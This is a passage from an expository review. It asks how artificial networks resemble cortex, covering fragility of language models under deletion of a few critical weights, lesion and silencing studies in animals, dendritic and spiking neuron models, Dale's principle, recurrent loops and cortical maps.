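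Larger parts of these models can still be critical. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, and its average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8. Removing experts at random made almost no difference. These findings are compatible, because a model might survive the loss of any one of an expert's millions of weights but not of the whole expert. The three critical weights that Wesel found in Qwen3 were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified as critical.

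The evidence that models without experts keep working when parts are lost is weak. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights from each of five other models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and saw no effect. But the work on Llama-7B had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, and Qin and colleagues found four critical units in versions of the same Llama 3.2 models.

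Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, used a better guide to which weights matter. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how steeply the model's error changes as the weight changes. Deleting about 1,500 weights for which this product was extreme, or one in two million, cut Llama 3.2-3B's scores to nearly zero on most of their tests. Deleting at most two weights per million made Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B collapse too. Given an arithmetic problem about a boy called Greg, the damaged Qwen3-4B just repeated the name.

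Some developers are now trying to remove the likely cause of this fragility. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Qwen3-Next has gates that weaken attention sinks, and the developers of LongCat-Flash penalised both sinks and enormous values during training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gates reduced the enormous values in two small models. Only deleting a model's most important parts can show whether these changes also protect it from targeted deletion. The direct tests so far suggest that many newer models are still fragile.

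### Noise, silencing and lesions in cortex

Cortex is noisy even when it is healthy. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. They argued that such disturbances would quickly scramble a code that relied on precise spike times, so cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. The nearest equivalent in a language model is rounding all the weights to save memory, which adds a small error to each. Apple reports that simple rounding works about as well as more sophisticated methods, as long as the enormous values stay precise.

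No one is known to have lost language because three cortical neurons died. Electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy must damage many more neurons than that, and the patients can still talk. Comparing these cases with the language models isn't fair, though, because researchers searched the models for the units whose removal did the most damage, whereas an electrode hits whatever lies in its path. Deleting random units does little harm to networks either. Qin and colleagues cite a 2001 proposal by Yuri Arshavsky that particular brain functions depend on a few special neurons, but nobody can yet test this by ranking all the neurons in a living cortex and silencing the top few.

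In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait, and then lick left or right. While a mouse waits, activity in its premotor cortex predicts which way it will lick. The team used light to silence this area on one side of the brain during the wait. When the light went off, the predictive activity quickly returned, and the mice still mostly chose correctly. After the team silenced both sides, the activity did not return, and the mice chose badly.

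The intact side had evidently restored the plan on the silenced side. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres showed that each could also hold a plan by itself. In 2021 Guang Chen and colleagues found that the two sides were more independent in some mice than in others. When they were independent enough, each side kept its memory while the other was disturbed, but otherwise a disturbance could spread between them.

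The recovery Li and colleagues saw involves more than averaging, because the activity of the disturbed neurons themselves recovers. If you silence some units in a network whose signals run only forwards while it processes a photograph, later layers may compensate, but nothing restores the silenced units' own activity.

In people and other animals, permanent damage to both hemispheres is also often disastrous where the same total amount of damage on one side has little effect. Anna Schapiro and colleagues reproduced this in 2013 with a network divided into two halves that jointly produced its output. Damage to one half distorted and weakened its signals, so the intact half dominated the output. When they split the damage evenly, both halves contributed distorted signals of equal strength, and neither could correct the other. This explanation depends on later units having fixed weights, because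 if they rescaled the weakened signals to full strength, they would amplify the distortion too.

Damage to one side of the brain can be serious. A stroke in the language areas, usually on the left, can leave someone unable to speak fluently. Strokes destroy continuous patches of tissue, so redundancy helps only if the spare neurons are outside the patch. Brain damage can also affect some categories of knowledge more than others. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes two stroke patients who matched words to pictures better for living things than for inanimate objects, and four people with encephalitis who had the opposite pattern.

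Such cases are compatible with distributed codes, as are the face regions in IT. Deep networks can also develop separate parts for different categories. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise both faces and objects, without designing a separate system for faces. Removing the units that mattered most for faces impaired its recognition of faces much more than of objects.

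Comparisons with patients must also account for recovery. Michel Desmurget and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that slow-growing tumours can invade areas essential for speech or movement and cause few symptoms, whereas a sudden stroke in the same place causes severe ones. Slow growth gives the brain time to reorganise. Most deletion experiments on networks allow no retraining, so they resemble the hours after a stroke more than the months after it.

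### Damaged networks as models of patients

A network can also help explain what a specific deficit reveals about healthy cortex. In 1991 Martha Farah and James McClelland used one to show that a patient could be able to name tools but not animals even if the brain doesn't store the two separately. The network's meaning units were either visual, for what something looks like, or functional, for what it does or is for. It had no separate stores for living and non-living things.

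People marked the visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions, and these counts were used to decide how many visual and functional units an item should have. Definitions of living things had 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one, while definitions of non-living things had 1.4. After the network had learned items with these proportions, damage to its visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to its functional units mainly impaired knowledge of non-living things. Severe damage to the visual units also disrupted functional knowledge about living things, because their few functional units depended on support from the visual ones.

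Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton challenged the model in 1998. They argued that "functional" was too narrow a category, since it left out other non-visual facts about animals, such as where they live. When they counted all non-visual descriptions, most of the difference between living and non-living things disappeared. They also described a patient who had lost visual and non-visual knowledge of animals about equally but still had good visual knowledge of other things. They suggested that evolution had given the brain dedicated systems for categories such as animals. Farah and McClelland had shown that a category-specific deficit can arise without such systems, but not how it arises in any particular patient.

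Guest and colleagues found another weakness in this kind of argument. They re-examined a later model, which Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used to attribute two diseases to different kinds of damage within one network. Adding noise to the network's weights impaired the naming of animals more than that of artefacts, as in encephalitis. Cutting connections impaired both, as in semantic dementia, a disease that gradually erodes knowledge of meanings. One replication reproduced this pattern, but in another, which used the training items from an earlier version of the model, cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more than that of animals.

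The discrepancy came from the statistics of the training items, such as how many features the animals and artefacts had. In a second model, which learned sequences of routine actions, Guest and colleagues found that cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to weights or activity had equivalent effects. Only shrinking all the weights by a fixed factor had a different effect. A match between a damaged network and a patient may therefore reflect the choice of training items more than the workings of cortex.

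### Whether robustness is evidence of brain-like computation

Many systems that don't resemble the brain also tolerate damage. A simple error-correcting code stores each bit three times and reads it by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about three times in 10,000. A QR code can remain readable with nearly a third of its data damaged.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument in 1988. They believed that thought consists of operations on structured symbols, and pointed out that a machine could spread its symbols over many physical parts, so that no single part was essential. In their view, tolerance of damage depends on how the brain implements thought, and doesn't show what kind of process thought is. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford replied in 1990 that these two questions are harder to separate than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed,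 because facts about the implementation can limit which theories of thought are plausible. Even if Chater and Oaksford are right, robustness alone doesn't favour networks over symbolic systems, since engineers can build it into either.

The kinds of mistakes a damaged system makes are better evidence. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, may read "peach" as "apricot", which is similar in meaning, and may also confuse words that look alike. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to map written words to meanings and then damaged it in various places. It made both kinds of mistake wherever the damage was, although they hadn't designed it to do so. In networks of this type, activity settles into one of many stable patterns, and damage shifts the boundaries between them, so a word can end up with a neighbouring meaning. In a triple-copy code,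 by contrast, when two of the three copies fail, the wrong digit that comes out is unrelated to the message's meaning.

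## Can one artificial unit stand for one cortical neuron?

Comparing a deleted unit with a lost neuron assumes that the two do similar jobs. A unit keeps very little of the cell's biology.

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one layer of units between input and output, called a hidden layer, can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as you like, provided the layer has enough units. So in principle, enough standard units can imitate a neuron, however complicated the way it turns its inputs into an output. But leaving out a biological feature can change how many units a task needs, how easily they learn it, how much energy they use, and whether the network's parts correspond to anything in cortex.

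### Berkeley's objections

Berkeley (1997), in *Some Myths of Connectionism*, argued that philosophers were calling networks like those of the PDP group brain-like without comparing their units to real neurons. Neocortex contains about a dozen kinds of neuron, yet most networks used a single kind of unit, and nobody had said which neuron it was meant to simplify. Units send continuous values, whereas neurons send spikes in patterns that depend on the kind of cell and its recent activity. Training adjusts each unit's bias, but Berkeley knew of no evidence that neurons' firing thresholds change. One neuron usually moves another only 1–5% of the way to its threshold, whereas in a small network one unit can determine what another does. This last objection is weaker for larger networks, because a unit with thousands of inputs depends little on most of them.

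Berkeley conceded that researchers could make networks more biological, for instance by adding different kinds of unit or something like spikes. There is no obvious way to do the same for a program made of if–then rules. But Berkeley did not think this possibility made existing networks brain-like.

No useful model includes every property of a neuron. Gardner (2022) points out in *Where are the cores in this thing?* that neurons need mitochondria to stay alive, but that mitochondria probably do none of the computing. Nobody knows whether many other properties are essential to computation or just part of being a cell. One way to find out is to add them to networks one at a time.

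### Spikes and firing rates

The usual defence of continuous outputs is that they represent firing rates. Some of the best evidence for this comes from MT, a cortical area that processes visual motion. William Newsome and colleagues reported in 1989 that the number of spikes a single MT neuron fired during a two-second stimulus often indicated the direction of motion about as reliably as the monkey's choices did. The noise that London and colleagues measured in rat cortex also supports this view.

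A group of neurons can convey a firing rate quickly enough for fast recognition, even when a single neuron would be too slow. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues found that people's brain activity distinguished photographs with animals from those without in about 150 milliseconds. If the signal passes through ten stages in that time, each stage has 15 milliseconds, in which a neuron firing 50 times a second usually produces one spike or none. A hundred such neurons produce about 75 spikes in 15 milliseconds, and if they fire independently, the typical error in that count is about 12%. Correlated noise makes the real error larger.

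Spike timing carries information in some cortical areas. Stefano Panzeri and colleagues reported in 2001 that the timing of spikes in the whisker area of rat cortex gave 44% more information about which whisker had moved than the number of spikes did, mostly because of when the first spike came. Rats can also use timing to make choices. In 2008 Yang Yang and colleagues stimulated two places in rats' auditory cortex and found that the rats could base choices on timing differences as short as 3 milliseconds. A rate model of these areas would miss something that affects behaviour. There is less reason to think that a rate model would miss something that matters for recognising a still photograph.

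Spikes mainly change how many units a network needs to compute a function. Wolfgang Maass showed in 1997 that one spiking neuron can compute a function for which a standard network needs hundreds of hidden units, and that small spiking networks can compute whatever small standard networks can.

It is less clear whether spikes improve the match to brain data. *Spiking Neural Networks for fMRI-Based Visual Semantic Decoding* (2026) compared a spiking vision network with a non-spiking one of the same architectural family. In two sets of functional MRI recordings, brain activity predicted the spiking network's features more accurately than the non-spiking network's. But functional MRI follows changes in blood flow over seconds, so it can't show whether the brain uses millisecond timing. The paper suggests that the spiking network's sparser activity might explain its advantage, in which case a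 sparse network without spikes might do as well. The comparison also did not include a broad range of other vision models.

### How large a network does one neuron need?

A standard unit adds up all its inputs in one place. In a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of cortex, inputs on the same branch of a dendrite can interact before their signals reach the cell body.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much this adds by training networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one layer 5 pyramidal cell from the part of rat cortex that handles touch. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each small segment of the simulated cell's dendrites, sent in random spikes, and recorded the cell's voltage and output spikes. The networks had to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the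 preceding input.

They began with a much simpler simulated cell, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. Fully connected networks failed to imitate the pyramidal cell, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, it rated the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1% of the time.

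Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, a type of channel at excitatory synapses. An NMDA receptor lets current through only if the synapse has received a signal and the voltage around it has already risen. Neighbouring synapses can therefore strengthen each other's effects, even when their signals arrive tens of milliseconds apart, because the current fades slowly. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the cell just as well.

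The version published in 2021 put the depth at five to eight layers. Beniaguev had expected three or four, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021).

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, since their training may have missed a smaller one, so its depth should not be read as the depth of a neuron. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found much smaller networks in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They gave a model neuron about 20 internal memories that fade over time, and one hidden layer to combine new inputs with those memories. This matched the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, where the temporal convolutional network had needed around 10 million. Adding up the inputs on each branch before combining them reduced the figure to about 8,000.

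The original network therefore seems to have needed much of its depth because it lacked the fading memories of the cell it was imitating. But when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, the fit became much worse, so a single weighted sum with memory is not enough.

*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applies the same method to simulated human cells from layers 2 and 3, and reports that they were harder to imitate than their rat counterparts at every network depth tested.

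All these networks were trained to match simulated neurons driven by artificial input. If a simulation gets the dendrites wrong, the network trained on it has learned the same error. Even if the simulation is right, cortex may use only part of what the cell can do. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, leaves that question to future work.

### Human dendrites and the exclusive-or

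In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) recorded from neurons in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from people with epilepsy or tumours. They placed one electrode at the cell body and another on a dendrite. Injecting current into the dendrite often set off calcium-dependent spikes there. These spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank quickly as it increased. One cell fired when its dendrite received 260 or 275 picoamperes, but not when it received less or more.

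A response like this can compute an exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. A standard unit can't, for the same reason that it couldn't turn on for "wig" and "leg" but not for "weg" and "lig". If either input alone is enough to make the unit fire, both together will also make it fire.

Two layers solve the problem. Hidden unit A comes on if at least one input is on, hidden unit B comes on if both are, and the output unit subtracts B from A:

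| X | Y | A (X or Y) | B (X and Y) | A − B | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the exclusive-or in a simulated neuron whose dendrite had the response they had measured. Either of two groups of 25 synapses caused a large dendritic spike when active alone, but the two groups together caused a much smaller one. They did not show this in a living neuron with two sets of natural inputs. The dendritic spikes also varied in their effect on the cell's output. In 20 of 37 cells they never made the cell body fire, and only 4 of the 12 cells with repeated dendritic spikes that reached the cell body fired less as the current rose. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said in a news item from ECN Berlin that almost nothing was known about these dendrites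 in other species, and that information was missing about how they operate when the whole brain is active.

A single unit could compute an exclusive-or if its function f rose and then fell, for example by giving 1 for a total of 1 and 0 for totals of 0 and 2. The human recordings are therefore stronger evidence against the usual choice of f than against summing weighted inputs.

### What dendrites add to a trained network

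Even if dendrites make individual neurons more powerful, whether networks with dendrites perform better than those without depends on what is held equal in the comparison.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, used a simple model in which each of a neuron's K dendrites acts like a standard unit and the cell body adds up their outputs:

h = Σₖ f(wₖ · x + bₖ)

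Here wₖ · x is the weighted sum of inputs to dendrite k. Eight standard units with eight inputs each have 64 weights. Four neurons with four dendrites each and four inputs per dendrite also have 64 weights, but they send four numbers to the next layer instead of eight. Wu and colleagues rebuilt a standard vision network with such neurons and trained it on ImageNet. With the same number of weights, it performed about as well as the original if it had at least a quarter as many neurons as the original had units.

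Dendrites reduced the amount of communication needed. Fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, and brains also use a lot of energy to send signals over long distances.

Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) had found a larger benefit in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*. Their dendritic networks beat standard ones on several image tasks with far fewer weights. Wu and colleagues, who include Poirazi, think such gains come mainly from sparse connections, with each dendrite sampling only some of the inputs. A network of standard units can also be sparsely connected.

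The way a dendrite combines excitation and inhibition may matter more than its shape. A standard unit subtracts inhibition from excitation, giving E − I. In shunting inhibition, the inhibitory synapse opens channels that let excitatory current leak away, so its effect is closer to division. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, modelled this at the tip of a dendrite as

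u = E / (1 + E + I)

One study compared trees that all had 120 dendritic compartments but differed in the number of stages between the tips and the cell body. Extra stages did not help the networks classify clean images. Deeper trees with shunting kept more of their accuracy when the images were noisy, while subtraction worked better when the images became much brighter or dimmer. Spreading a limited number of inputs over several compartments also helped, but mostly in small networks.

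Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, asked how to divide a fixed number of adjustable parameters between adding neurons and making each neuron more complex. Networks with very few neurons did badly, as did networks of very simple neurons. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, the best network had 512 neurons with 15 internal memories each. With four times as many parameters, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 memories each. These results are a reason to doubt that the simplest unit is always best, but they don't show whether cortex has found the best balance, because cortex has to economise on energy and space.

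Dendrites may also help with learning several tasks at once. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a network with active dendrites and sparse activity far outperformed a standard one with 500,000 more weights. The paper attributes the standard network's worse performance to interference between tasks during training, which extra units didn't fix. So the standard network's problem was learning the right weights, which Cybenko's proof doesn't address.

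Simulating neurons in full biological detail is still too slow for most such tests. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation* estimates that training a network of anatomically detailed neurons on ImageNet with one graphics processor would take a month for each pass through the photographs.

### Dale's principle and cell types

A standard unit can excite some units and inhibit others. Most cortical neurons can only do one or the other, because they release the same transmitter at all their synapses, a rule called Dale's principle.

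Dale's principle barely limits what a network can compute. If its units' outputs are never negative, you can replace each unit with two copies that receive the same inputs, then give one copy all the positive outgoing weights and the other all the negative ones. The resulting network obeys the principle and has at most twice as many units.

Earlier versions of such networks often learned more slowly or less well than unconstrained ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, blamed unsuitable starting weights and fixing in advance which units were inhibitory. They changed the starting weights and let training determine which units were inhibitory. On 20 tasks involving memory and decisions, their network matched an unconstrained one and beat the earlier versions. It also forgot less when it learned tasks one after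 another.

When trained to choose the stronger of two noisy signals, a network constrained by Dale's principle developed two groups of units, each of which excited its own members and inhibited the other group. Neuroscientists had already proposed a similar circuit for such decisions, and an unconstrained network did not develop one. This is evidence that Dale's principle affects how a network solves a problem even when it doesn't affect the score. But the training let units switch between excitatory and inhibitory, which cortical neurons don't do while an animal learns a task, so it doesn't model how cortex acquires its mix of cells.

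Inhibitory neurons also differ in their targets. Some mainly contact cell bodies, some mainly contact dendrites, and some mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, included such differences in a model of mouse V1 with about 67,000 spiking neurons of 19 types. The model's neurons have no dendrites, but their connections follow measurements from real tissue, and each connection stays excitatory or inhibitory throughout training. Ito and colleagues adjusted the synaptic strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from mice watching moving stripes or a grey screen.

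After training, the model also responded realistically to natural photographs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the recorded firing rates, the typical cell type scored 0.65, up from 0.24 before training. One type of excitatory cell in layer 5 responded less reliably to repeated images than the layer's other excitatory cells, and Ito and colleagues found the same difference in data from real mice. In the model, all of these cells had the same training targets, so the difference probably came from how that type is connected, which a network with one kind of unit would leave out.

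However, circuits with different patterns of connection could produce realistic activity. When Ito and colleagues stopped requiring the model to have realistic distributions of synaptic strength, its activity could still be realistic, but the patterns of connection that had emerged in the original model were disrupted.

### Thresholds and neuromodulators

Berkeley's objection to trainable biases is weaker than it looks, because a bias has the same effect as a weight from an input that is always on. A neuron with steady background input could therefore adjust its effective threshold by changing ordinary synapses. Ito and colleagues' training adjusted the strength of background input.

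Neurons can also change how excitable they are. In 1999 Niraj Desai and colleagues blocked activity in cultured cortical neurons for two days, and afterward the cells fired more in response to the same injected current. But this kind of change appears to keep a neuron's activity within a useful range, whereas training adjusts a unit's bias to reduce the network's error.

Neuromodulators are a larger omission. Chemicals such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline spread through cortex and change how strongly many neurons respond to their other inputs. In 2008 Jose Herrero and colleagues found that acetylcholine increased the effect of attention on neurons in monkey V1, and that blocking one class of its receptors reduced it. A simple way to describe such effects is to multiply a unit's total input by a factor g:

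y = f(g Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

A standard unit could receive the level of acetylcholine as another input, but it would add this level to its other inputs, and a network needs several units to approximate multiplying by it. Transformers already multiply one signal by another when they compute attention, but they lack a single slow signal that alters a whole population of units at once.

### What else a unit could stand for

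A common reply to objections like Berkeley's is that a unit represents the average firing rate of a group of neurons. The average over many spiking cells changes smoothly, and a group that contains both excitatory and inhibitory cells can send both kinds of signal. This interpretation suits comparisons with voxels in functional MRI, but it is less suited to comparisons with single neurons in IT because averaging hides differences within the group. For example, if half the neurons respond to faces and half to houses, their average responds to both.

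Beniaguev and colleagues' work suggests the opposite, that one neuron corresponds to many units. They point out that only the first layer of weights in their network would correspond to synapses that learn. The deeper weights describe how the dendrites work and stay fixed whatever the animal learns. If they are right, cortex resembles a deep network in which training changes only some layers. Spieler and colleagues note that neurons may also be able to change outside their synapses, though how much they do so is disputed.

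A unit can't represent both a thousand neurons and a small part of one, so anyone who uses these replies has to choose between them. The choice affects how to interpret the deletion experiments. If each unit in a language model stands for a thousand neurons, silencing the three units whose loss made Qwen2.5-72B collapse is like losing three thousand particular cells. If one neuron corresponds to several hundred units, the death of one cell is like losing all of those units together, and experiments that delete scattered units at random test a kind of damage that doesn't occur in brains.

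## How much does it matter that cortex has feedback, layers and maps?

A network's abilities depend partly on how its units are connected. In most vision networks, signals travel one way, from the image to the output, but cortex has many feedback loops. Its cell layers also have a characteristic pattern of connections, and neurons with similar responses often lie side by side.

### What standard networks leave out

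Lindsay's matching of network layers to visual areas is standard in the leading models of the ventral stream, as Kar and DiCarlo (2023) explain in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*. This matching keeps the order of the areas but leaves out many of their connections. Almost every area that receives connections from another also sends some back, according to *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*. These return connections are called feedback. Neurons also connect sideways to others in the same area, so a V1 neuron's response to an edge can depend on what surrounds the edge. Both kinds of connection create loops, in which a neuron's output eventually affects its own input. A network with loops is called recurrent, and one without them is called feedforward.

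The connections between cell layers also follow a pattern. Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge (1989), in *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex*, proposed that cortex repeats one basic circuit. They stimulated the fibres that run from the thalamus to V1 in anaesthetised cats and recorded the voltage inside 53 neurons. Every neuron showed brief excitation followed by 100–200 milliseconds of inhibition. The inhibition peaked after about 28 milliseconds in deep-layer pyramidal cells and after roughly 110 milliseconds in those nearer the surface.

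A model with only three groups of neurons reproduced these responses: inhibitory neurons, pyramidal cells near the surface, and pyramidal cells deeper down. In the model, most of a neuron's excitation comes from other cortical neurons. The thalamus starts the response, cortical neurons amplify it by exciting one another, and inhibition stops it from growing out of control. When Douglas and colleagues blocked one kind of inhibition with a drug, the later excitation from within cortex grew and the early excitation from the thalamus barely changed, as the model predicted. They had tested only one area in one species, so the idea that the same circuit exists throughout cortex remained a proposal.

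Cortex also contains maps. Neighbouring points in V1 respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, and in cats and monkeys the preferred orientation also changes gradually across the surface. All the orientations meet at scattered points called pinwheels. Further along the ventral stream, neurons that prefer faces cluster in patches, as do neurons that prefer places. A convolutional layer keeps the map of the visual field, but its filters are in no particular order. You could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the network's output.

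| | Cortex | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Between nearly all connected areas | None | None within one pass, though a text generator adds each new word to its next input |
| Sideways influence | Extensive connections within each area | None within a layer | Attention mixes information from different positions |
| Repeated circuit | Several cell types with characteristic connections | Convolution, rectification and often pooling | Attention, then further processing at each position |
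| Maps | Visual field, and often orientation or category | Visual field only | Positions in the input, but no layout for the units at each position |

### Turning loops into layers

A feedforward network can imitate a recurrent one for a fixed number of steps. Suppose a layer of units receives an image x through weights W, and its own previous activity through sideways weights U. Its activity h at step t is

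hₜ = f(Wx + Uhₜ₋₁)

Starting from no activity, three steps give

h₁ = f(Wx), h₂ = f(Wx + Uh₁), h₃ = f(Wx + Uh₂)

For a single unit with Wx = 1 and U = 0.5, the activity goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75. Three feedforward layers produce the same numbers if each receives the image and the previous layer's output, and all use the same W and U. Researchers call this unrolling the network in time. Feedback between areas can be unrolled the same way.

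The two versions compute the same result, but the unrolled one needs more units. If 1,000 units all connect to one another, U contains a million weights however many steps the network takes. Unrolling ten steps requires 10,000 units, and nine million weights between layers if the layers don't share them. An ordinary deep network has different weights in each layer, so it isn't necessarily an unrolled recurrent network.

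Unrolling also fixes the number of steps in advance. A loop can run longer on a difficult image, or keep activity going after the image has disappeared, as premotor cortex does while a mouse waits to lick. Damage also affects a loop differently from an unrolled network, because losing one neuron from a loop is like losing the matching unit from every unrolled layer.

### Images that take longer to recognise

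In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar and colleagues (2019) looked for images that the cortex needs recurrent circuits to recognise. They showed 1,320 images to two monkeys and 88 people for a tenth of a second each, then asked which of two objects had appeared. They tested AlexNet's features on the same choices. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well as it did on 149 "control" images.

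The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For each 10-millisecond slice of the response, they trained a classifier to identify the object from a weighted sum of the activity, and noted when it became as accurate as the monkeys. This typically happened 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge image. IT began responding to both kinds at the same time, so the delay for challenge images was not due to signals reaching IT later. The delay was about the same when the monkeys looked at the images without doing a task.

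AlexNet gives one fixed response to each image, and this matched only the beginning of IT's response. It predicted 44% of the explainable variation in activity 90–110 milliseconds after the image appeared, but less than 20% at 150–200 milliseconds. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late activity better, by about six percentage points. So did CORnet, a small network with loops, and its later steps matched the late activity better than its early steps did. These results are consistent with the idea that extra layers can perform some of the same computations as loops.

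No obvious visual property set the challenge images apart. Small, off-centre or partly hidden objects tended to take longer, but these properties predicted the delay only weakly. The gap between the monkeys' performance and AlexNet's predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.44.

Kar and colleagues also replaced the image with a meaningless pattern, called a mask, after 34 to 267 milliseconds. Researchers think such a mask disrupts recurrent processing but spares the first forward sweep of activity. The mask impaired recognition of challenge images more than of control images at every duration except the longest.

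All this evidence is indirect, because the team had not switched off any loops. Kar and DiCarlo tested the loops more directly in 2021 by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex that exchanges signals with IT. Late activity in IT then carried less information about the objects, and the monkeys did worse on the images that IT normally takes longest to solve. In Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, DiCarlo describes the prefrontal contribution as automatic.

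It is less clear what the loops compute. The late activity could be an improved guess about the object, but *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals* suggests that some of it signals a mismatch between what one stage predicts and what another receives. Neurons in an intermediate face area soon reduced their responses to normal arrangements of facial features relative to jumbled ones, while neurons at a higher stage kept responding more strongly to the normal arrangement. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* found that recurrence in people affected early visual cortex first and then a later object area, where it shifted activity towards more complex features.

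### Do loops make networks more like people?

If loops can replace layers, they should let a network perform well with fewer parts. *Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, a 2021 paper by Aran Nayebi and colleagues, makes this case and describes recurrence as a trade-off between performance and network size. An animal's visual system has to fit inside its skull, so the smaller size could explain why cortex uses loops even for tasks that a deeper feedforward network can do.

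Adding recurrent connections to a network won't necessarily make it recognise objects as people do. *Beyond core object recognition* argues that recognising partly hidden objects requires recurrent processing. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested 218 people and 15 networks on partly hidden objects and on objects with cluttered backgrounds or scrambled detail. Some networks were feedforward, and the others had sideways connections, feedback or both. Masks reduced people's accuracy mainly on the harder images, which suggests that people needed recurrence for those.

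Maniquet and colleagues found that networks with more weights were more accurate, and that loops made no significant difference to accuracy once size was taken into account. The most accurate network was a large feedforward one. Loops did not make the networks' mistakes more like people's, and among recurrent networks, the larger ones matched people's confusions between categories less well. Architecture has less effect on how well networks predict brain activity as they get more training.

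These results count against the particular loops in these networks more than against recurrence in general. All the recurrent networks ran for five steps, and their training included no deliberately hidden or scrambled objects, so it did little to teach them to fill in what was missing. The test also compared final answers, whereas the strongest evidence from monkeys concerns how activity changes over time. Recurrent networks have predicted people's response times better than feedforward networks of similar size.

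### Giving units a place on the sheet

Loops change what a network computes, but a map could exist only because it saves space or wiring. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, explored how maps might arise by placing the units of each convolutional layer on a simulated sheet of cortex. They trained the network to reduce

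total loss = task loss + 0.25 × (sum of the layers' spatial losses)

The task loss trained the network, without labels, to respond similarly to altered copies of the same photograph and differently to different photographs. A layer's spatial loss was low if nearby units responded more alike than distant ones. The network had no connections within a layer, so moving its units after training would not change its outputs.

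An early layer developed an orientation map about as smooth as the one in macaque V1, but with only about two-thirds as many pinwheels. A late layer developed patches for faces, bodies, places and written characters, similar in number and size to those in people. But it also had patches for objects, which the human data did not show, and a large place patch with face patches on either side, an arrangement not found in people.

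The smoothness of these maps is weak evidence for the model, because the training rewarded it. The pinwheels and patches are better evidence, since the loss contains nothing about orientations or faces. However, Margalit and colleagues chose the spatial weight of 0.25 by comparing the resulting maps with brain data. The training task also mattered, since a version trained to name objects with the same spatial weight developed no category patches.

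Adding the spatial loss did not improve linear predictivity. When Margalit and colleagues instead paired each voxel with a single unit, the spatial network matched human brain activity clearly better than the others. Linear predictivity can miss this improvement because it uses a weighted sum of units, which can match a voxel even when each unit responds quite differently from it. By one measure, the late layer's activity varied in about 13 independent ways with the spatial loss and 28 without it, compared with 17 in people. Part of the better match may arise because voxels average over neighbouring neurons, and so should resemble units that respond like their neighbours.

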